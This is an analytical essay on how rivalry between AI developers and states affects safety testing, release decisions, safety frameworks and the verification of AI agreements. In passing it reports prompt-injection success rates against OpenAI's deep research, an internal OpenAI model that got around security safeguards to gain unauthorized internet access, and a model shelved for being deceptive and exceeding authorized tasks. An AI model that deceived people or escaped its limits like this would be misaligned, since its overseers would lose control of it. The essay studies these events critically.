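OpenAI published the system card for deep research on February 25, 23 days after the product's first release. Subscribers paying $20 a month got access the same day, as Willison (2025) notes in *Deep research System Card*. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it completed its main safety work before the February 2 launch, then carried out "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before expanding access.

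Some of the testing therefore took place while paying customers were already using the product. One risk OpenAI studied was prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page take control of the model. The most successful attack, which used images as well as text, worked 5 times out of 27 on the version without safeguards and once out of 38 on the final version. OpenAI never released the version without safeguards to the public, so these results don't show that customers in early February were using an unprotected model.

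The last link of the chain holds only if OpenAI dropped or cut a test that its own rules required. The documents show late disclosure and a release in stages, with more testing before each expansion, but they do not show that OpenAI dropped or cut a required test. The late disclosure still mattered, because for 23 days people outside OpenAI had to rely on its claim that the testing had been adequate.

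### What Washington did

Some of the American policies that favored speed came before the alarm. On January 20, the day DeepSeek published R1, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to give the government safety test results for their most powerful models. The next day he announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Officials and companies had prepared these decisions before R1 came out, so it can't have caused them, although it gave their supporters a new argument.

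In April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China and censoring answers, and said it had very probably copied American models. It also cited reports that the company used tens of thousands of restricted chips. It recommended wider export controls, better enforcement and preparation for strategic surprise in AI. The committee read uncertain evidence pessimistically, but its main remedy was to slow China down.

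Amodei's essay had made the fullest case for that remedy. He argued as follows:

1. When training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps rising.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. A company can hide $1 billion of smuggled chips, but hiding $100 billion is much harder.
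4. Export controls will therefore decide whether China has such AI at the same time as the United States.
5. If only the United States and its allies have it, they may be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Critics saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the rules had allowed some of the chips DeepSeek used to train it, had banned others too late, and were never meant to stop the rest in such small numbers. The defense is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test. He counted DeepSeek's mixed collection of chips as a sign that the controls were working, and he would presumably have counted a weak Chinese model as one too. In his essay he also argues for preserving a lead, and he does not recommend releasing American models with less testing.

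The U.S. government resumed chip sales to China in 2025, which it would hardly have done if it were acting on a worst-case assessment of Chinese AI. In April it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Amodei had wanted to ban. In August it granted Nvidia and its competitor AMD licenses to sell such chips in return for 15% of the revenue. Lutnick had said in July that the United States did not sell China even its third-best products, and Beijing responded by discouraging purchases. According to Asianet Newsable, Altman told reporters that he was worried about China and doubted that export controls would be enough.

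Washington also tried to learn more. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the September report.

### Ordinary competition for customers

Commercial rivalry explains most of what OpenAI did at least as well as fear of China does. R1 was a free alternative to a product that OpenAI charged for. OpenAI made o3-mini available to free users. Compared with o1-mini, it also tripled the daily message limit for some subscribers and cut the price for developers by 63%. A company trying to keep its customers would take all of these steps, but they would do little to counter a secret Chinese program.

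OpenAI also had American competitors. Google already offered a tool called Deep Research when OpenAI launched its own under the same name. Kevin Bryan, an early user quoted by Mowshowitz, described OpenAI's version as essentially Google's idea combined with o3. Google's product is therefore at least as plausible a reason for the launch as DeepSeek's R1.

There were also signs of haste before R1. Sources told Wired that when OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed and used software not designed for commercial products. If that is accurate, OpenAI was already cutting corners while it led the field in reasoning models and before DeepSeek released V3.

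DeepSeek being Chinese may still have added to the pressure. Weil spoke of the United States winning a race, and Altman worried about a world built on Chinese models. Separating this effect from ordinary competition would mean knowing how OpenAI would have reacted if a French or Canadian startup had released the same model at the same price. Nvidia's shares would probably still have fallen, because the model would have raised the same doubts about spending on chips, but a congressional investigation would have been much less likely.

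The episode is a poor test of how leaders respond to a hidden program, because DeepSeek had released its model for anyone to examine. Within days, Amodei could compare its cost with the trend and Weil could judge it to be some months behind OpenAI. The U.S. government still took eight months to publish an evaluation. If DeepSeek had kept R1 for its own use or given it only to the Chinese military, American officials would have had only rumors about its chips and spending.

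## How AI companies' safety policies and release decisions depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which safeguards each danger requires before the company trains or releases a model. Several frameworks now include conditions about what other developers do. Companies write these conditions in advance, so they are better evidence than remarks made after a launch of how a belief about a rival is supposed to affect safety work. They are still only promises, and the company usually decides for itself whether a condition is met.

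### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) repeated the commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would have to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic later described this as a commitment it had made regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

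On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides safety measures into a list the company plans to carry out whatever its rivals do and a more demanding list for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally. It promises a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, but says the goals are not hard commitments.

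The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. On its own, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, invest in ambitious security research, and publish what it finds. The industry list would instead require a developer to argue convincingly that stealing the model wouldn't make a government more likely to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's own chief executive couldn't misuse it, and that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. A company could take every step in Anthropic's plan and still be unable to make that argument.

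Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place, since RAND had judged the strictest standard of security against theft to be "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasized rivals more, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Attack of the Fanboy.

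### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's policy sets out a collective-action argument:

1. The risk to the world depends on all AI developers together.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards, others may go on without them.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the industry.
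4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 3. Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If one pauses, the risk falls to 2%. The pause does harm only if it roughly doubles the risk from the other developer. That could happen if the second developer won the first one's customers and expanded recklessly, or if it lost the benefit of safety research that the first would have published. Both are plausible, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of the size of either effect.

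Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up a firm commitment because of what rivals might do later. Because Anthropic says it considers the situation likely, not just possible, this isn't quite a worst-case assessment, but the policy gives no probability that a reader could check.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had objected to OpenAI's late safety report on deep research, severely criticizes the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. In a companion post, he identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. If he is right about trust,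 the change could encourage worst-case assessment by rivals, who would have more reason to plan as if Anthropic's written promises did not exist.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company was always free to revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The employee admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. The old policy allowed the change, but people who had read it as a firm promise still had reason to feel misled.

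### Three scenarios, and who has to prove what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest version and in effect since July 8, still includes some commitments to delay in an appendix on competitors. The appendix describes three scenarios, two of which depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

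| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
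| General upleveling | It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both commitments to delay require Anthropic to know a lot about all its serious competitors. Suppose there are four, and for each one Anthropic is 90% sure that it is not close to a highly capable model. If those judgments are independent, Anthropic can be only 66% sure that none of the four is close (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). To be 90% sure about all four, it would need to be about 97% sure about each. One of the four might be a company or government laboratory in China that publishes little, which would make it harder to assess.

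The first commitment therefore does not apply when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. If Anthropic were a year ahead but could not show it, the policy would not require it to wait. The second commitment has the same weakness, because careful but secretive rivals would not give Anthropic the strong evidence that the commitment requires. Neither commitment covers a close race against at least one rival whose safeguards are poor or unknown, which is where fear of a rival is most likely to cause haste.

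The first commitment is also easier to end than to trigger. It takes effect only with clear evidence, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, and a credible rumor about a competitor might be enough to change that belief.

Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant" in the appendix, and readers can disagree about what the appendix requires. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers a dangerous fault in a new model. On the post's reading of the appendix, the company must delay until it has contained the risk or used up the two months. A company lawyer might answer that a rival two months behind will "soon" have such a model, so Anthropic does not have to delay.

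Under the break-even rule for rushing, the government in the first example would have waited if it had put the chance of the rival's arrival at 5%. At 5%, Anthropic's first commitment would require delay only if the company counted evidence that left this much doubt as "clear evidence". The commitment resembles worst-case assessment in that a possibility the evidence has not ruled out can cancel the duty to delay.

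But a company that no longer has a duty to wait doesn't necessarily have a reason to hurry. Anthropic writes in the same appendix that it may also hold back models in circumstances the three scenarios don't cover, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. It added a clarification in April, and says in its update log that it had always been free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

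A separate rule limits Anthropic's use of rivals as an excuse. If the company judges that AI across the industry poses a high risk, and goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its risk report must address what it knows about those companies' capabilities and safeguards. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic can redact the public version, but directors would still see the estimate of rivals they were relying on.

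### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

From November 2026, the appendix was no longer purely hypothetical. Anthropic meets its threshold for automated AI research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means making two years of progress at the baseline pace in one year. If AI normally improved ninefold a year by some measure, it would have to improve 81-fold.

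On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this statement with the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

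The nonprofit METR, an outside evaluator, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

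Anthropic does not appear to have said which of the three scenarios now applies. It says in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. According to Zinner, the company doesn't identify the future models it has in mind or say when it expects the acceleration. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a highly capable model is "imminent", as the first scenario requires.

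If such a model is imminent, neither commitment to delay is likely to apply. The first scenario would require clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The second scenario would require strong evidence that all of these close competitors had catastrophic risk under control, but OpenAI had reported serious trouble containing one of its own models that September.

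### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a model with dangerous capabilities and does not protect it to a comparable standard. But OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

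Google DeepMind is vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It also says its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", a sentence that includes no standard of proof for judging whether they have.

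| Company | What a finding about rivals can do | What happens if the company is unsure about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Create a duty to delay | The duty does not arise, though the company may still pause |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Permit weaker safeguards | The usual safeguards stay in place |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Affect whether it adopts its own protocols | The company decides |

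Suppose all three companies heard an unconfirmed report that a Chinese laboratory had secretly built a model as good as theirs. The report would change nothing under OpenAI's rule, because the company could not rigorously confirm it. The same report could release Anthropic from a duty to delay. Google DeepMind could respond either way without contradicting its written policy.

OpenAI's clause therefore protects better against worst-case assessment, but only for the safeguards it covers. It doesn't set how many weeks testers get with a model, so OpenAI could shorten testing without invoking the clause. A company can also rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did, if it finds them too burdensome to keep.

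### Less time to test

The best evidence of shortened testing comes from journalists' interviews with staff and outside testers, and it mostly concerns OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had a domestic rival in mind.

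In April 2025 the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. GPT-4 went through about six months of tests before its release in 2023, while some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

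OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That can explain some of the change, since automated tests can run overnight, but it is a weaker explanation for cutting the time people spend exploring a model, which led to the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described. The people quoted were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but eight people describing the same trend is fairly strong evidence that testing time had fallen. The report doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped a test its own rules required, so it doesn't fully confirm the last link in the chain.

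The Financial Times attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. All three are American companies that were selling or giving away products OpenAI could examine.

### Delays in the autumn of 2026

The public record for late 2026 contains better evidence of delays than of shortened tests. In September, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

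On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. In November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, in a statement titled "Managing frontier AI risk".

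OpenAI tested a nearly finished model, disliked the results and gave up a planned launch while its competitors were close behind. This is good evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always overrides caution. But a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

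Anthropic's delay is better evidence of the company's beliefs, because it explained how it weighed the downsides. On November 30 it announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this pause as a step to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. According to Constantin, the release pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve, and more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

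Anthropic also set a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models. A pause in public releases doesn't limit this kind of internal use. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and some far more powerful AI. Six waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

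Anthropic had given little sign that it would slow down alone. Dawn reports that in June it argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would only change who was in front. It wanted the leading companies to slow down together and give credible proof that they had. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

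Anthropic's October prospectus suggested the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of its proposed slowdown only if the whole industry joined in. He also noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. About a month later, Anthropic nonetheless delayed training by six weeks. That is a small slowdown, but neither the June argument nor the commitments about competitors seem to have required any delay.

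Anthropic may have found it easier to delay because it had already raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The LessWrong post had imagined a pause costing the company perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. Investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting, though one day's trading can have many causes and a six-week delay is much milder than the crisis in the post.

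### American competitors and the Chinese state

Amodei treats foreign governments and commercial rivals as separate problems. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and warns that declining to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He returns to both problems in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he doesn't think the threat from those states justifies building AI in all circumstances.

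Anthropic's policy makes a similar separation. It discusses foreign states mainly as actors that might steal model weights or misuse models, and its response to that danger is better security. The argument for dropping the old pause commitment refers to other AI developers.

By Amodei's estimates, American rivals are the tighter constraint on how long Anthropic can wait. He writes that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American company, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over China. If China were the only competitor, Anthropic could delay several times as long and still be ahead.

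The two fears also call for different remedies. Congress can impose the same limits on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Amodei asks, so that none of them loses its place by being careful. American law can't slow a Chinese laboratory in that way. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to the objection that China would catch up is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. On that view, fear of China is a reason to restrict chips rather than shorten tests.

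The reports of shortened testing are consistent with this, since the competitors they name are American. The best-known case of a Chinese company affecting an American schedule is Altman's promise to bring some releases forward after DeepSeek's R1, which was also a public product. Companies may still assume the worst about one another's unreleased models, which they can't see any better than outsiders can. Internal launch records could show whether an estimate of a competitor's unreleased model ever changed a release date, but no company has published such records.

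## Whether one side can verify the other's restraint

Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that another party is keeping to a limit. Without it, a promise to hold back does little to reassure a planner who assumes the worst. Soviet officials, for example, kept telling their scientists that the United States was making biological weapons after President Nixon had renounced them. Promises about AI are especially hard to check because a developer can copy a finished model onto other computers and use the same model for office work and for planning attacks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that data centers and chips are the only ingredients of AI research with much of a physical footprint.

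### Showing enough without showing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they would catch any cheating. But inspectors also learn other things. A visit that shows a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

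In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the first state must expect to lose at least as much from cheating as it gains. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, this means

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is what the deal saves the two sides compared with conflict, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. A cheater loses the benefits of the deal if the other side catches it, or once its success becomes known.

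If λ = 20%, S = 30, G = 100 and k = 2, cheating is worth 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18, and deterring it requires monitoring that catches at least 50% of attempts. If λ rises to 30%, monitoring has to catch about 90%. A technology therefore needs much closer monitoring if a secret program could succeed quickly, as many people expect with AI.

The security requirement limits how much inspectors may learn. Suppose spies and satellites catch only 30% of efforts in the first example, so a deal needs inspectors. Of the 30 that the deal saves, the inspected state must get at least 18, or it would do better to shut the inspectors out and start arming. That leaves at most 12 to persuade the other state not to exploit what its inspectors have seen. A deal is possible if those secrets would be worth 5 to that state in a conflict, but not if they would be worth 20, even though both states would be better off with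 a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no banned weapons left, but its obstruction made it look as if it did and contributed to the 2003 war.

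### Why AI may be a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies for how easily an outsider can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is also widely used.

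| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: states accept intensive inspections | Drones, cyberweapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

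Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues' book, they place AI there and reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But to check an AI model, they would probably need its algorithms, training data and details of how its owner uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

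Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", whose members would make military AI recognizable by giving it special hardware or digital watermarks. This might help with AI in drones or missiles, but it would do little about a secret effort to build AGI, since the state could leave the watermark out. Vaynman and Volpe also say their plan assumes that reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its rivals, whereas worst-case planners usually assume that it would.

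The dead zone matters less for some kinds of agreement. A limit on the size of training runs, or a rule that developers test every large model before releasing it, would apply to both military and civilian AI, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart. Inspectors would still have to check compliance without learning too many of the other side's secrets.

### Seven ways of checking

The table summarizes the main methods researchers have proposed. Most of the ratings come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

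| Method | What it can detect | How it can fail | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | New chips that go missing between factory and data center | Misses chips sold before tracking began | Feasible while few firms make advanced chips |
| Data-center monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites look like ordinary buildings | Works now for large sites |
| Checks on training records | False claims about what a developer trained | Forged code or data, work on undeclared chips | Unsolved technical problems |
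| On-chip mechanisms | What each chip has been doing | Hacked chips, suppliers that one side distrusts | Some features exist, but owners could get around them |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips or activities at a known site | Inspectors visit too rarely or go to the wrong place | Ready now, but hard to scale |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Few people know, and they are loyal or afraid | Ready now, effectiveness unknown |
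| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Others may distrust the findings | Already in use |

**Chips.** Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments follow each AI chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three make the memory they need. Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

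A newer idea is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Location checks do not show what a chip is computing.

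Satellites can spot large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images detected every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the study, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

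A developer could save regular snapshots of a model during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results matched. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the chips had used. If 5% of the stretches were false and inspectors reran 50, they would pick at least one false stretch about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). However, Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to recognize data designed to fool the test.

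Security features built into chips could record the chips' activity and let another computer analyze the logs without showing them to a person. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But it would require China to trust chips designed by American companies, or the United States to trust chips designed by Chinese ones, and older chips might need replacing. Separate devices that record the traffic between chips could work with existing hardware, although the strongest versions need redesigned equipment.

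**Inspections.** Akash Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that physical inspections need some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough kind, with surprise visits and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible. Legal rights to inspect can also go unused. Scher notes that any member of the treaty banning chemical weapons can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has.

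**Whistleblowers.** Scher suggests paying people who report secret projects and offering asylum to their families. He bases this on an American program that rewards reports of financial crimes and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The method works best against large projects. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people.

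A government can use its own intelligence services to check on a rival without the rival's permission, which is why many Cold War agreements relied on them. Satellites and a Soviet colonel spying for the West corrected the American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. But a government that accuses a rival on secret evidence may be unable to convince anyone else, and the spying itself can increase mistrust.

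### What an imperfect check does to a belief

None of these methods is certain to catch a cheater, but an imperfect check can still change a decision. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is secretly breaking an agreement. A check catches 90% of cheating and gives a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be as follows:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
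|---|---|---|---|
| China is cheating | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| China is honest | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

After a clean result, the chance of cheating is 30 ÷ 695, or about 4%. After an alarm, it is 270 ÷ 305, or about 89%. In the first example of the break-even rule, rushing was the better choice only if the chance that the rival would arrive during the delay was above 20%. If a cheating rival were sure to arrive in that time, the official would rush without the check but wait after a clean result.

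The check has to be fairly good to make this difference. If it caught only 30% of cheating, a clean result would lower the official's estimate of the chance of cheating from 30% to 24%, and rushing would still be the better choice. A satellite search for small data centers could easily be that weak. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the 90% and the 5% are illustrative.

An official who assumes that China is cheating whatever a check finds will learn nothing from it. A very suspicious official can still learn from checks. Someone who starts out 99% sure of cheating would be 91% sure after one clean result but only about 10% sure after three, provided the three checks could not all fail for the same reason. The American analysts who took the lack of evidence in Iraq as a sign of successful concealment came close to ignoring the results altogether.

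With the numbers above, 35 of every 305 alarms would be false alarms about an honest rival, and might start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Running several checks catches more cheating but also produces more false alarms. An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate an alarm before anyone acts on it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies can't inspect one another, but some have begun letting in outsiders who can report what they find. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. In October Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did this because some of the evidence about safety would help criminals or competitors, so it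 can't publish that evidence but can let someone else examine it and publish conclusions. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can remove confidential information from their reports.

Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, outside evaluators could only roughly estimate how fast the company was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks examining the data and held some 15 interviews. Their estimates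 from test scores still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they did the analysis.

In METR's autumn report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that this had happened and to describe in general terms what was missing. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redacted information was mostly unimportant to the conclusions. The difference is probably due to the reports' subjects. The spring report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, while the autumn report was about what was making Anthropic's research faster, which a competitor would want to know. Companies face the same trade-off between transparency and security here as states do.

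A rival that reads the November report learns that Anthropic is speeding up. It also learns METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Bot Mutiny describes as substantially uncertain. But the rival can't see most of the strongest evidence, so it will have trouble judging how long the acceleration will last. That could encourage worst-case assessment. A company that had thought it was level with Anthropic may even take the report as a reason to hurry.

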